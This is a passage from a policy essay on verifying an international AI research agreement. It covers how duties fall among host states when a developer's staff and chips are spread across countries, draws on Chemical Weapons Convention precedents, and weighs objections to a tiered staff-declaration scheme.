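Suppose an American developer has a pretraining lead in London, a reinforcement-learning team in Zurich and rented chips in Malaysia. Scher and colleagues anticipate such arrangements in their draft agreement, which forbids each state to assist banned research in any way. A state therefore can't excuse itself by saying that it hosts only the employee or only the chips.

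The staff declaration could work as it did for the cloud engineer in Norway. The developer's home state, here the United States, would have the main duty. Britain and Switzerland would provide a place for interviews, and Malaysia would be responsible for access to the data centre and its roster.

The Chemical Weapons Convention divides responsibility in a similar way when one state has a facility on another's territory. The inspected state keeps its obligations, the host must help, and both receive notice at the same time. If the host has not joined the convention, the inspected state must take "all necessary measures" to secure access, or show that it tried.

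That last rule could let a developer put its most sensitive team in a country outside the agreement and truthfully report that the host country had refused entry. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring everyone to agree, before starting work on a covered project, to be interviewed in a participating country. This would inconvenience the developer, but it would know about the condition when it chose where to open an office.

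### Objections

The tiered definition is complicated, with three tiers, four ways into the first and several expiry dates. States already struggle with simpler declarations. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, found that low participation, doubts about accuracy and a lack of analysis had limited the value of the declarations states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention.

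Most states would have little to do, though, because they have no covered projects. The biological weapons forms let a state tick "nothing to declare", and an AI form could do the same. The burden would fall on a few governments and on developers that already keep most of the records. If negotiators still found the burden too great, they could start with the named tier and site interviews and add the counts later. The BioWeapons Prevention Project argues that reporting should cover only the most relevant information, because anything more obscures what matters. This is a good reason to keep the named tier small and to drop any role category that inspectors never use.

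Disputes at the boundaries are harder to avoid. Lawyers could argue for months about what counts as a "major part" of a project, or whether someone who replaces a faulty chip has done technical work on training. The tiers make these arguments less important, because someone who moves from the first tier to the second remains within reach of inspectors. A single mistake should be corrected without an accusation of cheating, but a pattern of mistakes needs a stronger response, because otherwise a state could keep putting its best people in the wrong tier and claiming each case was an error. For example, if inspectors checked a random sample from a developer's counted tier and found that more than one in ten people belonged in the named tier, the developer might have to name everyone in the counted tier for a year.

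A more serious objection is that the people a secret project would most like to recruit might go unnamed in the counted tier. An engineer who has worked on two covered models is useful, less closely watched than a famous lead, and free to leave without a yearly check. Lowering the requirement for the named tier from three models to two would include that engineer, but it would also put more people at risk if the list leaked. The choice of three is a guess. After a year or two, inspectors could compare old rosters with people's present jobs and see how many they had lost track of. If most of the missing people had worked on two models, the parties would have good reason to lower the requirement.
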